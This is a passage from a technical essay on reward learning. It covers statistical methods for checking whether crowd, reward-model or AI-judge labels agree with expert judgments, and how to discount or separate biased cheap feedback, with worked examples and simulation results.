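Two findings are less encouraging for reward learning. Tasks with only two possible labels, such as choosing between two answers, need more items, and even with 200, better judges passed only 82% of the time. Human agreement was also below 0.2 on most datasets that compared AI outputs. The margin is wide when people barely agree, and in simulations with human agreement below 0.05, an AI that answered at random passed between 62% and 92% of the time. Omar and colleagues therefore advise against using the test when agreement is below 0.2. The general readers who compared literary excerpts, with a kappa of 0.08, would probably fall below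 that limit.

### Testing crowd labels and reward models

Calderon et al. and Omar et al. built their tests for AI judges, and neither group applied them to crowd labels or reward models. The same calculations work for these sources because both tests treat the AI as one more annotator. A reward model's label is the answer it scores higher, though the analyst must decide how small a difference in scores counts as a tie. For a crowd, the label can be one worker's choice or a majority vote. The vote shows a shared lean more clearly, as in the running example.

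The human panels should contain only specialists. When Omar and colleagues simulated a large and a small group of annotators with different standards, an AI that followed the large group usually passed, while one that followed the small group rarely did when the large group dominated the pool. Mixing crowd workers with specialists would therefore favor an AI judge for agreeing with the crowd workers, as the three judges that Jha tested on MultiPref tended to do.

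All-specialist panels are expensive because several specialists have to judge each item. Three specialists judging the same 100 items must make 300 judgments. If each of the forty corrections in the running example concerned a different draft, no two specialists judged the same item. The corrections could still be used in a prior-data conflict check, but they couldn't show how often the specialists agree.

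A pass also applies only to the setup that the analyst tested. When Jha changed just the format of an AI judge's verdicts, the judge agreed with its earlier verdicts on only 47.2% of 500 items. An analyst who changes the prompt or the output format should run the test again.

### Who has to prove what

A conflict check assumes that the sources agree unless the evidence shows otherwise, while a replacement test, such as the two above, assumes that the cheap source is inadequate unless the evidence shows it is good enough. When the evidence is weak, the starting assumption is retained in either test.

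Statisticians have criticised the first approach in other fields. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Seeking evidence of absence*, compare it to a criminal trial, where "not guilty" means only that the prosecution didn't prove its case. Robinson and Froese (2004), in *Model validation using equivalence tests*, similarly point out that a bad model of forest growth passes more easily when there is less data. Robinson, Duursma and Marshall, in *A regression-based equivalence test for model validation*, add that more data should make a good model easier to validate, but under the usual test it only makes the model easier to reject.

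In an equivalence test, the null hypothesis is that the difference exceeds some margin. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (2026) extends the idea from averages to whole distributions. A non-inferiority test, such as AltRA-Test, is the one-sided version, used when only a shortfall matters.

The case from earlier, with 75% agreement between experts and 66% agreement with the cheap labels, shows how the two approaches can diverge. For each item, one expert's verdict is the reference. A second expert scores 1 for matching it and 0 otherwise, the cheap label gets a score in the same way, and the analyst subtracts the cheap label's score from the expert's. The average difference is 0.09. If its standard deviation is 0.6, then

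z = 0.09 / (0.6 / √n)

which is 1.5 for 100 items and 3 for 400. The next table compares this with two replacement tests, whose z measures how far the observed gap lies below the margin. The conflict check reports a conflict when z is above 1.96, and a replacement test accepts the cheap source when z is above 1.64.

| Items | 95% interval for the gap, in points | Conflict check, z | Replacement test, 10-point margin, z | Replacement test, 20-point margin, z |
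|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | −10 to 28 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 100 | −3 to 21 | 1.5 | 0.2 | 1.8 |
| 400 | 3 to 15 | 3.0 | 0.3 | 3.7 |

With 40 items, the conflict check detects no conflict, so an analyst who relied on it would pool the labels. Both replacement tests fail, so an analyst who relied on either would not pool them. The decisions differ on the same data because the default is to pool under the conflict check and to keep the labels separate under the replacement tests. With 100 items, the conflict check and the 10-point test still lead to opposite decisions.

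With 400 items, the conflict check detects a gap, and the cheap labels pass the 20-point test. Both results are consistent because the gap is very probably above zero and below 20 points. Whether a gap of that size is acceptable depends on how the labels will be used, not on statistics.

Assuming by default that cheap labels agree with expert judgments risks letting a biased crowd outvote the specialists, while assuming that they are inadequate risks throwing away good labels. Even a cheap source that matched experts exactly as often as another expert does would need about 220 items for an 80% chance of passing the agreement test with a 10-point margin, and about 890 with a 5-point margin. An analyst with forty expert judgments will therefore nearly always rely on the default, and should choose it according to which mistake would be worse.

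Bilinski and Hatfield recommend looking at a range of margins and reporting the largest violation the data can't exclude. With 100 items, the analyst can rule out a gap above 19 points, and with 400 items, a gap above 14 points. These bounds are more informative than a pass-or-fail result, and readers can compare them with their own margins. If just two or three experts judged all the items, though, the bounds apply only to those experts.

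### Testing slices of the data

An overall agreement rate can hide a serious failure on one kind of item. Suppose the cheap labels match experts 75% of the time on nine-tenths of the items, which is also how often experts match each other. On the remaining tenth, where one reply flatters the user, the cheap labels match experts only 35% of the time. The overall rate is then 71%, 4 points below the 75% ceiling, and with 400 items and the same standard deviation, z is 1.3. On the 40 flattery items alone, the gap is 40 points and z is 4.2.

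Real judges show this unevenness. When Calderon and colleagues tested AI judges on images of skin lesions, they passed on questions about colour but did poorly on questions about shape. On safety ratings of chatbot conversations, Omar and colleagues found four AI models that passed against the whole pool of annotators. When they repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, only one model passed in every group. The other three all failed among Latinx annotators, though narrowly.

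Dividing the items by the experts' verdict can also show whether AI judges are stricter or more lenient than experts, which a single agreement rate can't. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, the AI judges confirmed 89% to 98% of the failures that experts found, but agreed less often when the experts said an answer had met a requirement. The judges were consistently stricter than the experts.

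Each additional slice requires more evidence. For an AI judge tested in five subject areas with three annotators each, Calderon and colleagues recommend correcting all 15 p-values together, which lowers the threshold for an isolated win from 0.009 to 0.001. Slicing also leaves fewer items for each test, which makes the choice of default more important. In a slice of ten items, a conflict check will usually find no conflict and a replacement test will usually reject the cheap source, whatever its quality. As with features, it is therefore better to name a few slices in advance and collect enough expert judgments for each.

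### Choosing which items experts review

Random sampling wastes expert time if the failures are concentrated in a small subset of items. The analyst can fit one reward to the cheap feedback and another to the expert feedback, then send experts the items on which the two rewards score different answers highest. These new expert judgments must be separate from the ones used for fitting.

In the running example, the crowd's reward ranks the more agreeable reply higher unless it loses more than 0.3 units of accuracy for each extra unit of agreeableness. The specialists' reward ranks that reply higher only if it gains at least 0.5 units of accuracy for each extra unit of agreeableness. The two rewards rank every pair between these limits in opposite order.

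Suppose they disagree on 1,000 of 10,000 pairs, and the specialists can review 200. As before, the crowd's reward matches the specialists on 35% of the disputed pairs and 75% of the others. If the specialists review 100 pairs from each group, the crowd's reward matches them on 55% of the reviewed pairs, well below its 71% agreement across all 10,000.

*Active Testing* (2021) describes the same bias in tests of machine-learning models. Picking the items on which a model is least certain makes the model look worse than it is, because those items are harder than average. The remedy is to weight each result by the inverse of its chance of selection:

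estimated agreement = (1 / M) × sum of sᵢ / (N · qᵢ)

Here M is the number of reviews, N is the number of available items, qᵢ is the probability of choosing item i at each draw, and sᵢ is 1 if the reward matches the specialist and 0 otherwise. In the example, each disputed pair gets a weight of 0.2 and every other pair gets 1.8, which brings the estimate back to 71%.

The weights remove the bias but don't always improve precision. Here, the standard error of the overall rate is 3.9 percentage points, compared with 3.2 for 200 pairs chosen at random. *Active Testing* does better than random sampling because it chooses items specifically to make the overall estimate precise. *Active Surrogate Estimators* (2022) continues that work and argues that repeatedly retraining a helper model to choose the next items can be worthwhile, since labels usually cost far more than computing.

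Targeting disputed pairs is much more useful for deciding which of the two rewards predicts the specialists better. When both rewards rank the same answer higher, they are right or wrong together, so those pairs can't show which is better. If all 200 reviews went to disputed pairs, the specialists would agree with their own group's reward about 65% of the time, giving z = 4.4. A random sample of 200 would contain only about 20 disputed pairs, giving z = 1.3.

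An analyst who reviews only pairs on which the two rewards disagree can't estimate the overall agreement rate, because reweighting can't correct for pairs that had no chance of being selected. The analyst would also miss any mistake the rewards share, such as ignoring the same property. Some reviews should therefore go to pairs chosen at random from the whole collection.

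## What a detected conflict can mean

A conflict check can show that the crowd's labels, the specialists' corrections and the assumed models of both can't all be right, but not which of them is wrong. The gap of 0.8 in the running example could come from chance, a crowd that likes flattery, specialists who edit badly, or two groups that want different things. These explanations often predict different results for labels the analyst hasn't collected yet, so collecting those labels is usually the best way to tell them apart.

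### Chance

If the two sources agreed, a gap this large would occur in about one check in 700, so an analyst who runs hundreds of checks should expect to see one occasionally. Chance is hardest to rule out when a few specialists made all the corrections, because their shared habits make the standard error too small.

A fresh batch of forty corrections by different specialists would help show whether specialists in general disagree with the crowd. The new estimate would be negative about 12% of the time if specialists in general had the crowd's θ of +0.3, and about 98% of the time if their θ were −0.5. The analyst should judge the new batch on its own, since the first drew attention for being extreme.

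### Swapping the items

Besides being different people, the crowd and the specialists judged different items and gave different kinds of feedback. To separate these differences, the analyst can ask each group to judge the other's items. The specialists compare some of the crowd's pairs, and crowd workers, now under good working conditions, compare the specialists' drafts before and after editing. The table shows the estimates of θ expected under each explanation.

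| Explanation | Crowd on the specialists' drafts | Specialists on the crowd's pairs |
|---|---|---|
| The items differ (different situations or a missing feature) | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| The analyst misread the corrections (wrong alternatives or poor editing) | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| The crowd first labelled under poor conditions | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| The people differ (a shared bias or different values) | +0.3 | −0.5 |

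About fifty specialist comparisons would give an 80% chance of distinguishing +0.3 from −0.5. Several causes can act at once, so real results will rarely be this clear, but they should narrow down the likely causes.

### Different situations

Suppose the crowd judged small talk and the specialists judged answers about medication. Agreeableness may be welcome in small talk but sound like false reassurance in medical advice, so both groups could be right about their own items. Then no single θ describes what people want. Splitting one group's labels by topic would show this, because the same people would put a positive weight on agreeableness for one topic and a negative weight for the other.

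*Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) considers the possibility that working conditions alter raters' state and thereby systematically distort their labels. Tired raters, for example, might start picking whichever reply is more pleasant to read. If the platform shows items in random order, the analyst can check for such a shift by comparing each rater's early labels with their late ones.

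### A feature missing from the reward

Two groups with the same preferences can still appear to conflict. Suppose both give agreeableness a weight of +0.3 and unwarranted reassurance a weight of −0.8. Reassurance doesn't vary in the crowd's pairs, but in the specialists' drafts each unit of agreeableness comes with a unit of reassurance. Fitting a reward with no term for reassurance then gives agreeableness a weight of +0.3 on the crowd's data and 0.3 − 0.8 = −0.5 on the specialists' data.

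Bobu and colleagues, whose robot estimates β together with the reward, designed their method to detect missing features. They call β the robot's situational confidence. The robot keeps a joint probability distribution over θ and β, and after each human input u it updates the distribution with Bayes' rule:

b′(θ, β) ∝ P(u | θ, β) · b(θ, β)

If some θ explains the input well, the probability concentrates on that θ and a high β. If no θ does, the probability spreads over every θ at low β. When the most likely β is below a chosen threshold for every θ, the robot can stop and ask for clarification. Since choices depend only on the product of θ and β, Bobu and colleagues fix the length of θ at one to make β values comparable.

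They tested this with a robot arm that carries a cup of coffee from a shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's reward had three features: efficient movement, closeness to the table and distance from the laptop. Twelve people guided the arm by hand to demonstrate various goals.

| Goal people demonstrated | Goal among the robot's features? | What the robot inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the cup away from the laptop | Yes | The right reward with high β, from 10 of the 12 demonstrations |
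| Keep the cup away from one's body | No | Low β for every reward |
| The same, from another starting position | No | High β for avoiding the laptop, from some demonstrations |
| Keep the cup close to the table | Yes | Unclear from one demonstration, right from all twelve |

A high β doesn't rule out a missing feature, as the failure in the third row shows. From the new starting position, some people who moved the cup away from their bodies also moved it away from the laptop, so the robot learned the wrong goal with high confidence. The reassurance example would fail in the same way, because a dislike of agreeableness explains those corrections well.

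The last row shows the opposite problem. The reward counted the cup's distance from the table along the whole path, so the best demonstration under that reward would have dropped the cup to the table at once. Most people lowered it gradually, which made sensible demonstrations look noisy.

### Confidence in a correction

When a person pushes the arm mid-movement, the robot has to respond almost immediately, and the full joint calculation is too slow. Bobu and colleagues use a shortcut that asks how efficient the push was:

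β̂ = k / ( 2λ ( ‖u‖² − ‖u*‖² ) )

Here u is the person's push, and u* is the weakest push that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. k is the number of dimensions of the push, and λ is the model's weight on the person's effort. Someone who wants the cup lower pushes straight down, so u is close to u* and β̂ is high. Someone who wants to turn the cup upright may also lower it slightly, but a much weaker push would have lowered it just as far, so β̂ is low. In an invented example with k = 7 and λ = 1, a push of strength 5 gives a β̂ of 3.5 if a push of 4.9 would have changed the known features by the same amount, and 0.22 if a push of 3 would have.

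The robot turns β̂ into a probability that one of its known features explains the push, using earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew. It then multiplies its usual update to the reward by that probability, so it learns little from a push that those features are unlikely to explain.

Twelve new participants tried this method and a standard method with a fixed β, without knowing how either worked. In two tasks the robot carried the cup too high, and in two it held the cup at the wrong angle. The robot's reward included the relevant feature in only one task of each kind. Participants first saw the movement they were supposed to teach, so the researchers knew the correct reward.

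When the relevant feature was missing, the new method had significantly lower regret (p = 0.001), and its reward weights changed less during learning (p = 0.0025). When the feature was present, neither measure differed significantly. Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046), but their ratings of how well the robot did the task and understood what they wanted did not differ significantly. One would expect these results from a method that keeps the robot from learning the wrong thing but can't teach it the missing feature.

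More varied data make the robot less likely to mistake a missing feature for noise. But a low β can still result from either a missing feature or a wrong model of how people choose, as Bobu and colleagues acknowledge. Analysts who work with text can also ask the specialists what they were trying to fix, then look for drafts in which the suspected feature and agreeableness vary separately.

### Alternatives the expert didn't have

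A specialist's correction is evidence about the reward only relative to the alternatives the specialist had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2020), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, give the example of a shopper who buys an expensive pack of peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper, larger pack. A robot that assumes the shopper saw both packs will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

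They simulated this kind of mistake in four small grid worlds, where a person demonstrates the best route they know and a robot infers how much they dislike lava and delay. The effect depended on how the robot's assumed set of routes differed from the person's real one. The table gives the mean regret relative to a robot that knows the real set, so a negative number means the mistake helped.

| Could the person choose the best route? | Robot's assumed set | Mean regret |
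|---|---|---|
| Yes | Too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | Too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | Partly overlaps the real set | −0.001 |
| No | Too large | 0.23 |
| No | Partly overlaps the real set | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most mistakes did no harm. The average in the last row is high because of a few very large regrets, the worst of them 24.7. These can occur when the person has only poor routes to choose from and picks the least bad one, but that route is the worst in the set the robot assumes the person had. The robot then concludes that the person wanted the longest route with the most lava, when they wanted the opposite.

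The specialists' −0.5 could have a similar cause. If their editing tool only let them delete text, and deleting text usually made a reply less warm, they would lower agreeableness even if their θ were +0.3. An analyst who assumed they could also have added friendly sentences would read the deletions as a dislike of agreeableness.

The analyst can test this by showing the specialists the versions they supposedly rejected and asking them to choose. If they prefer the warmer versions, the assumed alternatives were wrong. Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large set of alternatives when in doubt, because that makes the worst case less likely. But the set in the deletion example is already too large, and the fourth row shows that an overly large set can also do harm when the best option isn't available to the expert.

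### Experts who are unskilled or wrongly modelled

A specialist may recognise a good reply but edit badly. To test for this, the analyst can ask the specialists to edit for a known reward, such as that of a reader who wants warmth above all else. If the edits still imply a negative θ, the problem is in the editing or in the analyst's model of how specialists edit.

Ghosal and colleagues use this kind of calibration to set β separately for each type of feedback. In simulations, they fitted β to five responses on each of four known rewards, then inferred an unknown reward from five more responses. The fitted β worked about as well as the true one, and much better than the usual default of 1 when the simulated people were very noisy.

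Setting β too high did more damage than setting it too low. If a person's choice falls short of the best option by g units of reward, the model gives that choice a probability of at most exp(−βg) under the true reward. For a mistake of two units, this limit is 0.14 when β is 1 and 0.00005 when β is 5. When β is too high, a single mistake can make the true reward look almost impossible.

Fitting β also helped with some systematic biases. With simulated people who were both short-sighted and overly influenced by extreme moments, it reduced regret from 0.37 to 0.11, while a perfect model of the biases reduced it to 0.05. It didn't help with people who overestimated the chance of good outcomes, so a calibration exercise should also check whether the inferred reward matches the known one.

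These experiments also showed that, when β was the same for both, demonstrations were more informative than comparisons at high values of β but less informative at low values. Demonstrations are therefore not always better evidence. A careless person giving a demonstration chooses among many options, most of which may reveal little about the reward, whereas a well-chosen comparison has only two options, and both are revealing.

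A small study with seven people supports calibrating each type of feedback separately. Each person gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five known rewards, and slippery controls made the demonstrations difficult. Fitting β improved the rewards learned from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons, which people answered almost perfectly. Fitting β helped most when the system could choose which type of feedback to request. In the running example, the analyst might likewise learn less from a correction made with an awkward tool than from a specialist's simple choice between two replies.

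In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that the inferred reward can be very wrong even when real behaviour departs only very mildly from the assumed model. Even a carefully calibrated model can therefore mislead, whether it describes the crowd or the specialists.

### Shared bias or different values

If the gap persists when both groups judge the same items in the same format, it probably comes from the raters themselves. The crowd may share a bias, or the groups may value different things. Labels alone aren't enough to tell which, because a shared bias toward agreeableness produces the same labels as a real preference for it.

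Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026) call this problem aliasing in *JABER*, a method for checking label quality. Suppose reviewers approve correct labels 80% of the time, and also approve wrong labels that fit their shared bias 80% of the time. An approval is then no evidence that the label is correct. But an analyst who assumes that reviewers approve wrong labels only 30% of the time will multiply the odds in the label's favour by 0.8/0.3 after each approval, or by about 18,000 after ten.

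Adding more AI judges has limited value for the same reason. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.206 between the errors of ten AI judges. For n judges whose errors all have correlation ρ, a standard formula gives the equivalent number of independent judges:

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten judges therefore provide about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. With the same correlation, a hundred would be equivalent to 4.7, and adding more would never raise this above 4.9. Using different model families and prompts didn't eliminate the shared errors. Some methods nevertheless treat agreement as a sign of quality. *DC-W2S* (2026), for example, scores a label's reliability partly by how little the cheap labellers disagree about it. This protects against one labeller's quirks, but labels that reflect a bias shared by all the labellers would get a perfect score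 for agreement.

To tell a bias from a difference in values, the analyst has to change what the raters know. For example, the analyst could point out the flattery to a random half of the crowd workers. If these workers switch to the less agreeable reply, they had probably overlooked the flattery. If they still prefer the agreeable reply, they may value agreeableness. Pointing out the flattery could also push workers towards the answer they think the researcher wants, so a neutral description is better than a warning.

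Some differences in values will remain after everyone is well informed. Chhan, Novoseller and Lawhern (2024), in *Crowd-PrefRL*, allow for this by treating a minority that consistently disagrees with the rest of the crowd as people with a different goal. Experts can also differ this way. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (2026), on building a set of expert labels for testing AI judges, accepts some disagreements between experts as "reasonable pluralism". It still settles them by majority vote if the experts can't agree, so anyone who sees only the final label can't tell that they disagreed.

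The hardest case is a user who enjoys flattery in the moment and regrets it later. Both reactions are real, and collecting more labels won't determine which one the reward should represent. Someone has to make that choice by deciding what the assistant is for.

### Letting the model learn whom to trust

Instead of diagnosing the conflict, a project could let the reward model work out whom to trust. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues propose a method of this kind, TriTrust-PBRL, in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026). It learns one reward for everyone and a trust value α for each person who gives feedback:

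P(person k picks A over B) = 1 / ( 1 + exp( −αₖ · (r(A) − r(B)) ) )

This is the Bradley-Terry model with a separate β for each person, written here as a trust value α that can be negative. A positive α means the person's choices follow the reward, and a value near zero means they are close to random. A negative α means the person consistently picks the worse option, so the model can learn from their choices by reversing them. The method rescales the trust values so that the largest absolute value is 1.

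The negative values create an ambiguity. Reversing the sign of the reward and of every trust value leaves all the predicted choices unchanged. In the running example, where accuracy never varies, two opposite solutions fit the labels equally well:

| θ | Trust in the crowd | Trust in the specialists |
|---|---|---|
| +0.5 | +0.6 | −1 |
| −0.5 | −0.6 | +1 |

Both solutions reproduce the crowd's +0.3 and the specialists' −0.5 exactly, so a conflict check on the fitted model would not reveal a problem, even though one solution implies that the specialists deliberately give misleading feedback.

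Hosseini and colleagues use the starting point of training to choose between the two solutions. They initially trust everyone equally and set the reward to zero, so the first update follows the majority. This leads to the correct reward if reliable people outnumber those who consistently pick the worse option, which they call the reliable-majority condition. They compare this starting point with a large random initial reward in 200 simulated runs for each mix of people.

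| Simulated people | Correct sign, reward starts at zero | Correct sign, large random start |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 reversed | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 reversed | 0% | 62.5% |

They also tried all 66 mixes of ten people. Starting from zero, the method found the correct sign about 99% of the time when reliable people outnumbered reversed ones, and about half the time when the numbers were equal. When reversed people were in the majority, it learned the opposite of the true reward.

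With a reliable majority, the method also trained simulated robots better. When one of four people gave reversed labels, a robot arm trained with the method swept an object into a hole in about 85% of attempts. RIME, which filters out suspicious labels, reached roughly half that rate, and training that trusted everyone equally rarely succeeded. In a walking task with 500 comparisons, replacing one of three people who labeled at random with one who gave reversed labels raised the score from 263 to 533, because the method could learn from consistent mistakes.

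### When learned trust favours a biased majority

These results are good evidence that learned trust can handle random raters and a few saboteurs. A crowd with a shared bias is a different problem. The argument that learned trust can make it worse has four premises:

1. A person's trust rises when their choices agree with the reward the model has learned so far. This is how the method works, since it has no other measure of reliability.
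2. The early reward follows whoever supplies the most labels. In the running example, if every label counts equally, the crowd's first push on θ is about 95 times as strong as the specialists'. A project could instead give each group equal weight, but it would then have to decide who belongs to which group.
3. The crowd's errors lean in the same direction, so they don't average out. Crowd ratings of empathy and the correlated errors of AI judges suggest that shared leanings are common, though not universal.
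4. Nothing outside the labels tells the model which direction is correct.

If all four hold, the early reward includes the crowd's bias, crowd workers gain trust for agreeing with it, and specialists lose trust for disagreeing. Hosseini and colleagues say that their method can fail this way when reliable people are in the minority. *Crowd-PrefRL* also assumes that most of the crowd shares the true reward, and its method for combining labels assumes that errors are independent.

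A 2018 result by Armstrong and Mindermann, which Skalse and Abate cite, is also a general theoretical obstacle. It shows that a learner can't recover both a reward and a model of the person's behaviour from a single dataset merely by preferring the simplest combination. Learned trust avoids part of this problem by assuming that everyone's choices depend on the same reward, but a conflict gives reason to doubt that assumption.

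A biased crowd is usually wrong about only some things. It may judge accuracy well but overrate agreeableness. A single trust value applies to both kinds of judgment, so the trust the crowd earns by judging accuracy well also gives weight to its bias toward agreeableness.

Learned reliability values also have practical limits. *REALM* (2026) learns one value for each annotator without any verified labels, and it ranked annotators correctly in its tests. But it gave an annotator with a true reliability of 0.9 a value of only 0.28 on a task that, like comparing two replies, has two possible answers. Learning these values also depends on knowing who gave each label. For one dataset without that record, *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) used the position of each annotation in place of the annotator's identity.

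### What trusted expert data add

A small amount of trusted data removes the fourth premise. If the analyst requires the specialists' trust to be positive, their forty corrections favour θ = −0.5 over θ = +0.5 by odds of about 2,400 to 1. These corrections moved the pooled estimate by only 0.005, but they are strong evidence when only the sign of θ is in question. Hosseini and colleagues leave such outside anchors to future work.

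If the crowd is right about accuracy but wrong about agreeableness, the model needs a separate term for the crowd's bias on agreeableness as well as the correct sign. With only the sign fixed, both groups would have positive trust, and the crowd would still determine θ because it outnumbers the specialists. The trusted data can help to estimate the bias. In the running example, the estimate is 0.8 with a standard error of 0.25, and it applies only to the kinds of replies the specialists reviewed.

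### When the experts are wrong

Using the specialists as an anchor assumes that they are right, which no calculation on the two sets of labels can confirm. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) similarly points out that calibrating an AI judge against a person's labels measures agreement with that person, not correctness.

Suppose 90% of an AI judge's approvals are correct. An expert who approves 90% of good replies and 20% of bad ones would confirm only 83% of those approvals. An analyst who knows the expert's error rates can recover the true 90% from the observed 83%, provided that the expert and the judge make mistakes independently. If they share mistakes, the expert's check can overstate the judge's accuracy. For example, a judge that copied an expert who was right 80% of the time would appear perfect.

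Agreement among experts doesn't prove they are right either. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) discusses an evaluation in which five human raters agreed closely, with a kappa of 0.83, but warns that five experts can share an interpretation that another qualified group would reject. For example, specialists who trained together might all learn to treat warmth as unprofessional. Their forty corrections would then reflect a shared bias, as the crowd's comparisons might.

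The case for trusting experts is therefore strongest where an analyst can check their judgments against independent evidence. The analyst can compare an accuracy judgment with the facts and test an editor's skill on a known reward. For agreeableness, the analyst could follow up with users to see whether those who received the warmer replies made worse decisions or later wished for a blunter answer.

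## Discounting or separating cheap feedback after a conflict

Once a check has found a conflict, the analyst must decide how much the crowd's 10,000 comparisons should count towards θ. Pooling counts them in full, but statisticians have several ways to count them less or to use them for something other than θ. Most of these methods, and the evidence that they work, come from epidemiology, archaeology and clinical trials. The exception is prediction-powered inference, which researchers already use to correct AI judges.

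### Learning the reward from experts alone

The strictest response is to stop the crowd from influencing θ at all. Let b be the crowd's bias, so that its comparisons reveal θ + b instead of θ. In the form used by Yu, Nott and Smith (2021), in *Variational inference for cutting feedback in misspecified models*, the cut posterior is

P_cut(θ, b) = P(θ | expert feedback) · P(b | θ, cheap feedback)

An ordinary posterior would have P(θ | all feedback) as its first factor. To fit the cut version, the analyst draws values of θ from the expert posterior, then estimates for each draw the bias b that would reconcile it with the crowd's choices. In the running example, θ stays at −0.5 with a standard error of 0.25, and b is estimated at 0.8 with the same standard error. The analyst uses the crowd's comparisons only to estimate b, so they don't change the estimate of θ.

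A simulation by Yu and colleagues shows the kind of error that cutting prevents. It uses 100 reliable measurements of a quantity whose true value is 0 and 1,000 measurements with a bias of 1. The analyst wrongly expects the bias to be small, with a standard deviation of 0.1. With these settings, the ordinary posterior is centred on average at about 0.47 with a standard deviation of 0.07, which all but rules out the true value. The cut posterior is centred near 0 with a standard deviation of 0.10.

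Cutting assumes that the experts' side of the model is right, including the prior. Tan, Nott and Frazier (2025), in *Optimization-centric Cutting Feedback for Semiparametric Models*, give an example in which a badly placed prior on the trusted quantity distorts the cut posterior too. This could easily happen with forty corrections. If the analyst used an earlier crowd to set a prior for θ with a mean of +0.3 and a standard deviation of 0.1, the cut posterior would have a mean of +0.19, even though the new crowd had no influence on it.

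With more than two sources, the analyst has to decide which sources may inform which others. *A General Framework for Cutting Feedback within Modularised Bayesian Inference* (Liu and Goudie, 2024) handles this by repeatedly splitting the model in two. One of its examples has a large health study that records only a rough substitute for each person's exposure, and a small validation study with more careful measurements. A project with specialists, crowd workers and AI judges could split its evidence the same way.

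### Tempering the crowd's likelihood

Tempering keeps the crowd's evidence about θ but weakens it by raising its likelihood to a power γ between 0 and 1:

P_γ(θ) ∝ P(θ) · P(expert feedback | θ) · P(cheap feedback | θ)^γ

γ is the influence parameter. At γ = 1 this is ordinary pooling, and at γ = 0 the crowd drops out. In between, the crowd's estimate stays at +0.3 but counts as if it came from fewer people, so γ = 0.01 turns 10,000 comparisons into 100.

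| γ | Estimate of θ | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.295 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | +0.25 | 0.06 |
| 0.01 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| 0.001 | −0.39 | 0.23 |
| 0 | −0.50 | 0.25 |

Even after the analyst discards 99% of the crowd's weight, the crowd still cancels out the specialists.

Tempering makes sense if the crowd's estimate is unbiased but the analyst has given it too much weight. For example, if the errors in the crowd's labels had a pairwise correlation of 0.01, 10,000 labels would carry about as much information as 99 independent ones. But tempering doesn't correct bias. With γ fixed at 0.01, a million comparisons would count as 10,000 and return the estimate to +0.295.

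Lowering the crowd's rationality coefficient β is not a substitute, because it would move the pooled estimate further from the specialists'. If β were 0.1 instead of 1, the crowd's information would also fall by a factor of 100, but its choices would be modeled as much noisier. The crowd's 57.4% rate of choosing the agreeable reply would then imply θ = +3.0, and the pooled estimate would rise above +1.5.

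An analyst can also temper each source separately. Frazier and Nott (2022), in *Cutting feedback and modularized analyses in generalized Bayesian inference*, give each source its own power and suggest leaving it at 1 for a source whose model the analyst trusts.

### Allowing for a bias of unknown size

A bias term states how far the crowd might lean. If b has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation τ, the crowd's estimate becomes evidence about θ with a larger variance:

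variance of the crowd's estimate = 0.02² + τ²

With τ = 0.5, the crowd's precision falls from 2,500 to about 4, the same as the precision of ten corrections. The estimate of θ is −0.34, with a standard error of 0.22.

Collecting more labels shrinks the 0.02 but not τ, so no number of comparisons can raise the crowd's precision above 1/τ². The next table compares tempering against a bias term chosen to give the same answer at 10,000 comparisons.

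| Crowd comparisons | Tempering, γ = 0.01 | Bias term, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | −0.01 | −0.01 |
| 100,000 | +0.25 | −0.01 |
| 1,000,000 | +0.295 | −0.01 |

The bias term is therefore the better model for a crowd whose members lean the same way. But its answer depends on τ, and τ = 0.05 would give +0.26 with high confidence. A τ of 0.76 best fits the observed gap, but one gap is very little evidence about how much crowds vary. Comparing several earlier crowds with specialists would give a better estimate of τ.

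A single b also assumes that the crowd's bias is the same for every kind of reply. *Externally Controlled Trials* (2026), a review of clinical trials that use data from outside patients, reports that a constant shift works well with little trusted data but can be too rigid, while a flexible bias function can use up most of the information the extra data would have added.

### Checking whether a cut is needed

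To help decide whether to cut, Yu and colleagues use the divergence check, which measures how far the crowd's labels move the experts' posterior for θ. They prove that this divergence equals the divergence between the full and cut joint posteriors for θ and b, so it also measures how much cutting would change the joint posterior.

The conflict p-value is 0.0014, as before, if the full model is ordinary pooling, but it rises to 0.15 if the full model already has a bias term with τ = 0.5, because a lean of 0.8 is not very surprising under that model. In that case, the analyst could reasonably keep the bias term and not cut.

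The check is slow because it refits the model for every simulated dataset, so Yu and colleagues use fast approximations to the posterior. In a 13-country study linking human papillomavirus (HPV) infection to cervical cancer, their approximation of the cut posterior took 68 seconds, compared with 14 minutes for standard sampling. The real data moved the posterior further than any of 100 simulated datasets did, which supported using the cut posterior.

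### Choosing how much influence to allow

Carmona and Nicholls (2020), in *Semi-Modular Inference*, combine tempering with cutting. The first stage learns θ with the crowd's likelihood raised to the power γ. The second estimates the crowd's bias at full strength for each value of θ:

P_smi(θ, b) = P_γ(θ) · P(b | θ, cheap feedback)

This posterior equals the cut posterior at γ = 0 and the ordinary posterior at γ = 1. It gives the same inference about θ as tempering, so the second stage matters only to an analyst who also wants to estimate the crowd's bias or predict its choices.

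They choose γ by how well the fitted model predicts new data. In 1,000 simulated datasets, each with 25 reliable measurements and 50 biased ones, the best value lay strictly between 0 and 1 in 36% of cases. The chosen γ gave a more accurate estimate of the trusted quantity than cutting in 46% of datasets, the same estimate in 53.8% and a worse one in 0.2%. These figures probably overstate the benefit, because with simulated data they could score predictions against the true distribution. With real data, an analyst has to estimate the score by a method such as cross-validation.

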